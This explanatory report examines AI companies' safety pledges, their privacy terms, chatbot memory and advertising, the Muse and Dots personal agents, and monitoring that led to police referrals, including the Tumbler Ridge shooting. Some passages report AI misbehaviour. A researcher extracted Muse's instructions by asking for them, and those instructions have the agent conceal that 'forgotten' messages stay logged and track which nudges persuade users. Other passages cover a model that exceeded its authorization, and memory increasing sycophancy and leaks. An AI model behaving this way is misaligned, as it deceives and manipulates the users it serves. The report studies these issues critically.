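Companies did worst in a technical area, protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but this can't be right, because even if the other five companies had all matched the top score of 66.7%, the average would be below 21%.) So companies didn't simply keep their technical promises and neglect their social ones. Weight security is a special case, though, because publishing the details could help thieves, and some of the signers hardly develop models at all.

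Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but several got full marks because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

The indicators for privacy and child safety were easy to meet. The pledge committed companies only "generally" to "advancing privacy", so Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could presumably have earned the privacy point while collecting more data about its users than before.

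The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed more than what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of compliance, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. The yes-or-no scores also don't distinguish token efforts from serious ones. The evidence is now almost two years old, and the companies have since rewritten many of their policies.

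The scores are also not proof that the pledge to the White House changed any company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge better matched what the first seven were already doing, in which case even a high score may reflect existing practice rather than the pledge's effect.

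### Has the focus narrowed?

The White House's general safety pledges have clearly shifted away from social harms and toward technical risks. In 2023 the companies promised to test for societal risks as well as weapons risks, but in 2026 they promised to monitor for weapons, cyberattacks and hacking. The EU moved partly in the same direction while writing its code. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional.

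Governments have continued to act on social harms, but mostly through separate and more specific measures. In September 2024, as part of a pledge to the Biden White House on sexual images made without consent, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others promised to source their training data responsibly and to test their models to guard against producing such images. xAI was not among them, and its chatbot later produced such images in large numbers. Duball reports that American states have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions about people. The EU has banned AI systems that undress real people.

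This division is defensible because a law on automated hiring can require an employer to explain a rejection, which would make little sense in a one-page accord about rogue models. But these measures leave gaps where only the developer could act in time. For example, a state law on hiring does nothing about a model that makes it cheap to track dissidents abroad.

The words that disappeared after 2023 may also have mattered less than they seem to, because hardly any company could fail to keep a promise to advance privacy "generally". Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and suggest a public report six months after signing. For instance, a company might promise to publish its model's error rates for each ethnic group on a standard hiring test before every major release. Outsiders could check that promise,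 since releasing a model without the figures would plainly break it.

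## How do companies limit their own use of personal data and personalisation?

An AI company can harm people through its product even if no customer misuses it. The company stores what people tell its chatbot, may train new models on it, and adapts the chatbot's answers to what it has learned about each user. Some companies also use this data to choose advertisements. Companies limit these practices mainly through privacy terms and user settings. The settings are now fairly extensive, but most default to the company's preferred option, and they do little for people mentioned in someone else's chats.

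### Training on users' chats

People often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. Someone who might search for "HIV treatment" may explain to a chatbot how they caught the virus. Companies want these conversations as training data, partly because they have already used much of the English text on the public web.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They classified the contents by hand, largely using categories from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default.

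The Google and Meta terms below are the ones that King and colleagues read in May 2025. The others are more recent.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | Retention and deletion | Who may read chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default; users can opt out | Keeps chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions | Authorised staff and contractors, including to improve models unless the user opts out |
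| Anthropic | On unless the user opts out | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days; never trains on a chat after the user deletes it | Safety reviewers, if the system flags a chat |
| Google | On by default; an opt-out exists, but the route to it is unclear | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 months if the user prefers; three years for chats that a reviewer has seen | Human reviewers |
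| Meta | On by default; no clear opt-out | As long as Meta needs the data for its products, legal duties or other interests | Contract workers |

xAI's terms in 2025 also let the company train Grok on users' chats unless they opted out.

Business customers get stronger default privacy protection than consumers. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic also exempts its commercial, government and education services. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. Consumers have to find the same protection in a settings menu, even when they ask about something as sensitive as a custody dispute.

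Until August 2025, Anthropic gave consumers the same protection, training on their chats only if they had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) then gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allow training, Anthropic keeps their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

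Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, and said the data would improve Claude's coding and its detection of scams. According to a client note from the law firm Goldfarb, *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may use the data by default unless users opt out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default probably matters more, because many people click through a pop-up without changing anything. The opt-out also has exceptions, which ConductAtlas says include chats flagged for safety review and any feedback a user submits.

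Deletion also has limits. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may keep a deleted chat for legal or security reasons, or if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account for training. Companies also can't easily remove a conversation from a model already trained on it, so a user who regrets mentioning an affair needs to delete the chat before the next training run. Companies don't tell users when that will be.

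Microsoft's terms suggest that a large developer can accept tighter limits. King and colleagues found that Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training, and does not train on the contents of uploaded files or the chats of signed-in users under 18. This is worth doing, although a long conversation can identify someone without naming them. Reporters who interviewed contract workers on Meta's chatbot identified at least one user from chats the workers shared.

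King and colleagues' headline finding that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats is weaker than it sounds. Google, one of the four, does so only if a teenager opts in. The researchers infer it for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI on the grounds that these companies accept 13-year-olds and don't mention treating them differently, but their own comparison table lists Amazon as not accepting teenagers. The researchers also assessed what companies wrote, so a company with careful practices and vague terms would look worse than it is. But users have only the terms to go on, and OpenAI had spread the relevant ones over at least six documents.

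### How a chatbot remembers

Personalisation usually leaves the model itself unchanged. Before the model answers a question, other software adds information about the user to it, much as an assistant might clip a few notes to a letter before handing it over. The information can come from:

- saved memories, which are short notes such as "vegetarian, lives in Leeds" that the user dictates or the system writes on its own
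- past chats, which the software searches for passages relevant to the new question
- inferred traits, such as a guess that the user is looking for a new job
- linked accounts, such as email, a calendar or a bank account

ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, or start a temporary chat that neither uses nor updates them. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI has also added a control called "memory sources", which shows some of the context behind a personalised answer. This is an improvement, but users still can't be sure what else affected the answer.

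ChatGPT may also use its memories of a user when it writes queries for outside search providers, according to an OpenAI help page quoted by King and colleagues. If it remembers that a user has coeliac disease, a request for nearby restaurants could pass that fact to the search provider.

Linked accounts give a chatbot far more personal detail than most people would type. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets users connect their bank accounts so ChatGPT can sort their spending and save "financial memories". Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that such data can reveal a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without full account numbers. She added that OpenAI had not said whether it might eventually use the data for advertising.

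### From harmless facts to a sensitive one

A system can infer something sensitive from facts that are not sensitive. Suppose 3% of the adult women who use a chatbot are pregnant. Over two weeks, one user asks which soft cheeses are pasteurised, wants ideas for alcohol-free drinks at a wedding, and gets help moving a skiing holiday to next year. Suppose also pregnant women are respectively ten, four and three times as likely as other women to make these requests.

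The odds that she is pregnant start at 3 to 97. If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 10 × 4 × 3 = 120, which makes the odds 360 to 97, or a probability of about 79%. If she has also linked her calendar, and it contains a new monthly appointment of a kind ten times as common among pregnant women as among others, the odds rise to 3,600 to 97, or about 97%. She has never mentioned a pregnancy and may not have told anyone about it.

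Language models are good at drawing the same kind of conclusion, though a chatbot doesn't do this calculation explicitly. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked models to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments in 520 real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

OpenAI says in its privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. This is one of the few limits on inference in any company's terms, but it appears not to cover sensitive conclusions drawn from ordinary data. In the example above, the data are about cheese and skiing, and only the conclusion is sensitive. A company would protect the user better by promising not to infer or store a pregnancy, an illness or a religion unless she has asked the system to remember it.

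### Does memory leak, or make a chatbot flatter people?

A chatbot that remembers personal information also has to withhold it when sharing would be inappropriate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models memory profiles of invented users, each with more than 100 personal attributes. The models then performed tasks for which some attributes were relevant and others were inappropriate to share with the recipient. A letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, for example, should not mention the tenant's depression.

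The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of such attributes after one task, but the total rose to 9.6% after 40. Models that leaked less were often less useful, because they also left out information the recipient needed. The users were fictional, so these rates aren't estimates for real conversations, but the accumulation is a concern for any assistant that someone uses every day.

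There is also some evidence that memory makes models more inclined to agree with people. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without that context. Memory profiles had the largest effect, making Gemini 2.5 Pro give overly agreeable answers 45% more often. But Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added text was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from longer conversations in general rather than from personal knowledge.

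The evidence that personalisation makes people dependent on chatbots is weaker. MIT and OpenAI researchers followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025 and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be partly because lonely people use chatbots more. The researchers also varied the chatbot's voice and the conversation topics, but not how much it remembered. A chatbot that remembers someone's divorce is probably harder to give up than one that doesn't, but nobody appears to have measured this properly.

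### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first to logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. It matches ads to the current conversation, past chats, memory and the user's earlier responses to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. It doesn't place them near topics such as health, mental health or politics, or show them to users it believes are under 18.

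Users can turn off personalised ads and delete their advertising data. Those on the Free plan can also avoid all ads by accepting fewer messages a day, and more expensive plans have no ads.

These protections are better than those on much of the web. But OpenAI excludes ads based on the topic of the conversation, and the pregnant user's questions were about food and holidays. An ad for prams beside a recipe might comply with the rule and still reveal her pregnancy to someone who sees her screen. OpenAI promises safeguards against narrow targeting, which could prevent this if they cover inferred traits.

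OpenAI also has a financial reason to use more of what it knows about its users, because advertisers would presumably pay more to reach people who were likely to buy. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reported that OpenAI initially charged advertisers $60 per thousand views, with a minimum commitment of $200,000.

OpenAI promises to keep chats private from advertisers, but it may still receive information from them about what users have bought. To advertise its own products elsewhere, OpenAI also gives marketing partners identifiers, such as a user's IP address or a scrambled version of their email address, which partners can match to their own records. Some American states classify this as targeted advertising, and users can opt out of it.

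Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its general chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps, starting that December in most countries. If someone asks about hiking, Meta may show them ads for hiking boots. The company excluded topics such as religion, health and sexual orientation, but users could keep their conversations out of ad targeting altogether only by not using the chatbot.

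Anthropic, by contrast, tells consumers in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude "remains ad-free" and that the company doesn't sell their data. This is the clearest limit in any of these terms, because users can easily see whether Anthropic has broken it. But Anthropic could drop it in a later revision, as it dropped its opt-in for training.

### Agents that act through users' accounts

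In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can manage email and book travel, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called Dots. Each agent runs on its own computer in the company's cloud and keeps working when the user is away. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* notes that such agents work best with broad access to people's data, apps and accounts.

Meta's Muse agent keeps unusually detailed records on the people in its users' lives. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, the security researcher Karan Joshi got the agent to copy out its internal instructions by asking for them in the chat. They describe an hourly process that can create a page for each person, with sections on their history, their relationship with the user and ways to strengthen it. Muse is supposed to leave gaps blank rather than invent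 details.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported on instructions for profiling users and their contacts. According to Business Today's summary, *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, Muse can record past disagreements, infer goals the user has never stated, and note which prompts work best on that user, such as short nudges after 10 p.m. Meta didn't dispute the findings.

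Meta argues in its defence that an assistant needs information about who people are. If a plumber sends an invoice, Muse can identify him as the man who repaired the user's bathroom. Meta keeps each user's data on a separate virtual machine, which other users and their agents can't reach. This reasonably addresses the fear that Meta is compiling one central file on everybody, but it doesn't help the plumber, who never agreed to have a page and can't inspect it.

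Two of the instructions are harder to defend. If a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the log, and Meta has told the agent not to draw attention to this. A user could therefore believe that a confession about a relative had been deleted when it was still there.

Once Meta removes identifying details, agents can also share lessons about which nudges persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues had to recruit 10,101 people to test whether a model could change minds, while Meta can learn from the ordinary behaviour of millions. Knowing how to get someone to bed on time can help that person, but the same knowledge would be valuable to an advertiser or a political campaign, and Meta's safety framework has no threshold for manipulation.

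Meta's own documents, as Arab 48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026) describes them, set out some further limits:

- Meta may train on conversations after removing basic identifying information, but users can opt out.
- It doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, although what the agent does on outside websites may indirectly affect the ads a user sees.
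- Internal policies restrict staff access to users' data, but nothing technical prevents it. Meta planned to add encryption later in 2026 that would.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on limiting what its agents can do. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that dots can sign in to websites without exposing passwords to the model. When dots look for ways to help without being asked, their tools are read-only, so they can't send messages or change files. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), users approve every purchase, and the payment system hides their card number from the agent and the shop.

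These safeguards are sensible protection against an agent buying the wrong sofa or sending an angry email, but they do much less for privacy, because an agent that can read ten years of email has already learned whatever is in it. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, about an earlier OpenAI agent, Privacy International asks what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. People who write to a Dots user are in the same position as Muse's plumber.

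Users of Dots also had only coarse controls at first. Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), citing tests by TechCrunch, reports that the agent would not accept read-only access to cloud storage. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, conceded that it needed "super granular" controls. He also said people had complained that the cautious early settings made the agent constantly ask for permission.

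Someone who gets 40 requests a day will soon approve them without reading, so asking more often can make consent less meaningful. In December OpenAI said that Dots had become less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given, and introduced a Privacy Center that puts the choices in one place. A better approach might be to let users exclude whole categories in advance, such as messages from a doctor or anything about their children.

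### What companies test before release

OpenAI tests whether its agents stay within the authority that users give them. A safety executive said GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI held back in September, "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's system card for Dots describes how the company tests safeguards such as waiting for approval before sending an email.

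This kind of testing protects privacy when an agent tries to open a folder the user has closed to it. It wouldn't catch an agent that combined authorised emails, receipts and calendar entries into a guess about the user's health, because the agent would have permission for each step. To catch that, OpenAI would need a test more like *CIMemories*, with a limit on how many sensitive facts an agent may infer or reveal without being asked. None of the four companies in the table above has published such a limit as a condition of release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track privacy over time doesn't exist, so a company that wanted to set a limit would have to choose its own measure.

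### The companies' case

Companies argue that personalisation makes their products much more useful, and they are right. A chatbot that forgets a user's allergy has to ask about it every time or may suggest a dangerous recipe. OpenAI adds that advertising pays for better free and low-cost access, which matters to people who can't afford a subscription. Training on real conversations also improves models for everyone who uses them.

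These benefits justify collecting some personal data, but they don't justify every default setting. A company could offer memory to people who want it and leave training on their data switched off until they agree. It would get less data, because most people don't change their settings. For the same reason, a user's failure to opt out is not strong evidence of consent.

The companies also point to the controls they offer. Careful ChatGPT users can get real protection by opting out of training, turning off memory, deleting old chats and using temporary ones. These controls are less help to the many people who don't know about them, and they don't protect users' friends and relatives. For example, when users connect their phone's address book to OpenAI's services, the company uploads details of contacts who have never used those services.

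Existing data protection law could fill some of these gaps. California law gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive information. But it doesn't forbid companies to collect personal data, and the United States has no general federal privacy law. King and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete improperly used data and the algorithms they had trained on it. As of their 2025 study, it had taken no such action against a large developer of language models.

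European law is stricter, and regulators have used it to limit training. In 2024, X let xAI train Grok on users' public posts through a setting that was on by default. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court that August, and X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August. Users elsewhere had to turn the setting off themselves.

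## When does monitoring users for safety threaten their privacy?

A company can find out that someone is planning a murder with its chatbot only if software or staff examine what people write. They would also be examining diaries, crime novels and confessions that people have made to nobody else. Companies mostly limit the intrusion by having software scan nearly everything and staff read only what it flags. That is a sensible start, but a flag can lead to a stored record, a ban or a visit from the police, and the company largely decides when each should happen.

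### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the procedure most clearly. Suppose a man writes for a week about his hatred of a former boss and then asks how to find out where she parks. OpenAI first uses software to check for violations, including classifiers, reasoning models that analyse conversations, and hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. If the software flags the man's chats, a trained reviewer reads them in context, including any pattern in his earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that gets him banned, or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

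Most cases end there, between OpenAI and the user. In a small number, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. The man can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a police referral.

A flag also lets the company keep the data for longer. Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms allowed it to keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A novelist whose murder scene set off a classifier could therefore have a safety record for years.

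Frontier safety frameworks call for only part of this chain. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that accompanies the scaling policy, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, along with access controls and intelligence on attackers. OpenAI lists account monitoring as a possible safeguard for a model at the High level. But when either company looks for a user who might commit a school shooting, it is enforcing a usage policy. A school shooting falls far below the scale of harm these frameworks address, so a company could comply fully with its framework without looking for potential shooters.

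### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees discussed whether to report her. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

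OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since changed its criteria to account for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, which suggests that the earlier criteria relied heavily on such details.

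OpenAI considered privacy too. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on the Journal's reporting, describes a summer 2025 meeting at which staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. OpenAI was then making roughly 15 to 30 police referrals a year. Its investigators wanted many more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. The company also worried that police arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family.

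In one of the ten cases, a boy in Texas had ChatGPT role-play an attack on his school for hours at a time, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders did not report him, and the employees know of no violence he has committed since. The decision was hard because reporting him might have stopped a shooting, but it might also have sent armed police to a boy who only had a morbid fantasy.

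On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About two dozen other people survived with injuries. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI had to ask provincial officials for help contacting the national police.

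Other people had also seen warning signs. Jones and Acharya reported in *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) that the police had removed guns from her home and later returned them. Nobody can be sure that a referral in June would have prevented the attack.

In the 26 February letter, O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which software flags violence. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago". The company therefore seems to have relaxed them before the killings without rechecking accounts it had already banned. Solomon later said OpenAI would apply the new standards to old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new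 safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

Altman publicly apologised for the failure to alert the police. Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in April, and 30 more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. By late November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in one US federal court, including one by British Columbia's government, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* (2026).

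The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". In the September suits, they also allege that the company's public relations side, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear them. By mid-September it had filed dozens of such motions (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

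The province's government is suing OpenAI for telling the police too little, while its independent privacy commissioner is examining how the company handled personal information. OpenAI is contesting the commissioner's order to produce documents.

### How many innocent people would a good classifier flag?

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). At that pace it would make 800 in a year, more than 25 times the rate before Tumbler Ridge. The company has not said how many led to an arrest or were mistaken.

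Attackers are so rare that even an excellent classifier mostly flags other people. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a year, and 500 of them are planning an attack and writing about it. A classifier that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 495 planners and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they clear 99% of the innocent users and pass on 90% of the planners, the police receive about 446 correct reports and 5,000 mistaken ones, or about 11 innocent people for every planner. The company could instead make the classifier stricter, so that it catches only 60% of planners but wrongly flags 0.001% of other users.

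| | Sensitive classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Planners flagged, out of 500 | 495 | 300 |
| Innocent users flagged | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Planners reported to police after review | 446 | 270 |
| Innocent users reported to police after review | 5,000 | 50 |

With the strict setting, the company mistakenly reports 4,950 fewer people to the police, but it also fails to report another 176 planners. Which setting is better depends on how many of those planners would attack someone and on what the police do when they arrive. The calculation may also overestimate how accurate reviewers are, since a story dark enough to fool the classifier could well fool a person too.

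Under the sensitive setting, reviewers read the chats of half a million innocent people. Those people lose some privacy even when nobody calls the police, though the loss is much smaller than if staff read everyone's chats.

### The case against wider reporting

Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, told CIVICUS Lens that a broad duty to report would push companies to refer ambiguous cases, such as someone writing fiction or describing a fear. Companies do have an incentive to over-report. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits over a warning it didn't give, while a user it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came. Machado adds that some hate speech detection systems disproportionately flag African American English, and he wants companies to test threat detection for the same bias.

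A user whom an AI company reports to the authorities can be detained before a court has ruled on their guilt. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

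OpenAI links to this case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, and a threat to a child is among the strongest reasons for a referral. But the lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports experts' concerns about using chats as evidence without their full context. The replies matter because a chatbot that plays along, as ChatGPT did with the boy in Texas, may lead users to write more violent messages than they would have written alone.

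People may also stop writing about sensitive subjects if they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by roughly a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. That study concerned government surveillance, and nobody seems to have measured the same effect for chatbots, but some effect is very likely.

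Monitoring could do the most harm to people in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company had said that August that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, but a frightened user may not know that. A new mother may also have unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, a common symptom that women very rarely act on. She needs to be able to describe them to someone, but her words could look much like a threat.

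Therapists also face this conflict between safety and privacy. Since 1976, California's courts have expected them to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A reviewer at an AI company has only a stranger's transcript to judge by, while a therapist knows the patient and can ask another question at the next session.

Machado wants legislators to set a clear threshold for reporting, require human review, bring in trained threat assessors for ambiguous cases and give people a remedy if a company wrongly flags them. This would be better than leaving the threshold to a company that can change it again after the next scandal. Companies can also do more before they report a user. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on hurting another person, which is far less intrusive than a police visit. It also promised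 a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates.

### Thirty days of stored prompts

Monitoring for catastrophic risks also reduces users' privacy. A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. To find the pattern, the company has to store the requests and compare them.

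One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Staff completed the report and sent it to the company's leaders on 29 March 2026. On 5 May Anthropic decided not to set a further public goal on the subject, saying it had begun a "major project" on retention for certain future models. None of the roadmap's remaining goals was about protecting users' privacy.

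As a result of that project, on 9 June Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for 30 days. Until then, some business customers had zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store this data after processing it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

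Anthropic's consumer plans already stored chats, so the change affected businesses, and many of them objected. In August OpenAI offered them an alternative, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends the company only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff never see the content, except for images that may show child sexual abuse.

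Anthropic announced a similar system in September and began an early rollout on 23 November, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but can store it in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans. If it finds a problem, the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but only the customer can see the conversation. In the meantime, some businesses can use the Fable models with no data retention.

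This system seems a good way to catch a thief who has stolen a bank's password, since the bank wants to know. It is less convincing if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, because they would be investigating themselves. It also widens the gap between businesses and everyone else. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* that more than 100 large customers helped design the new system, while the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

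In *Covered Models*, Anthropic says it applies the rule to models that cross capability thresholds, so a threshold meant for technical risks reduces privacy. By January 2027, Anthropic also aims to have software that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. If someone changed its instructions, the software could presumably look for political dissidents too, so users need limits on both what it may search for and who may read the results.

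### When governments ask for the data

A government with the right legal order can also obtain anything a company stores for safety. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of requests for the first half of 2026, and an earlier OpenAI report covers the previous six months.

| Type of request to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details and other data, but not content | 224 | 620 |
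| Content, such as what a user wrote | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794 in half a year. In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they cover only government requests, not the referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

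Under a policy published in 2025, OpenAI requires a government to identify the accounts and period its request covers. If OpenAI follows this policy, it should rule out requests for data on everyone who asked about a certain protest. But a court can override a company's limits on storage. In 2025 a US judge made OpenAI preserve even deleted chats for several months because of a copyright suit by the New York Times.

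Child abuse accounts for by far the most reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, in the first half of 2026. One user or image can produce several reports, and the centre reviews reports before passing them to the police. US law obliges companies to report apparent abuse images they find, but not to search for them. Matching a known image also takes much less interpretation than judging whether someone means a threat, so this system is a poor model for reporting violent talk.

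### Age prediction and identity checks

Companies also analyse behaviour to work out who is a child. OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. If the system predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT gives them less practical information about weapons, even if nothing suggests violent intent. OpenAI may also notify parents when it suspends a teenager's account over violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026).

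Asking everyone for proof of age would be more accurate than predicting it, but more intrusive. Prediction spares most adults that check. But if a system mistook 2% of 400 million adults for minors, 8 million people would have to choose between a restricted chatbot and proving their age. OpenAI lets them prove it with a selfie or an official document through Persona, an identity-checking company.

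Collecting identity documents to protect children creates a risk that the documents will leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside supplier may have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to prove their age. A company can reduce this risk by having the age-checking service confirm only that a user is an adult and then delete the document.

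Identity checks also serve technical safety. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some organisations that use its API to verify themselves with a person's official identity document before they can use certain advanced models. This makes it harder for a banned attacker to return under a new name. But it also shuts out people who lack an accepted document or have good reason not to show one, such as a dissident who doesn't want a record of using the service.

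### Studying usage without reading individual chats

For some purposes, a company doesn't need to know who wrote what. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes one method. A model summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title such as "help with job applications". The system discards groups that contain too few users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations.

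The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has used Clio to research jobs and look for misuse around elections. Clio also found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation in the network had broken the rules.

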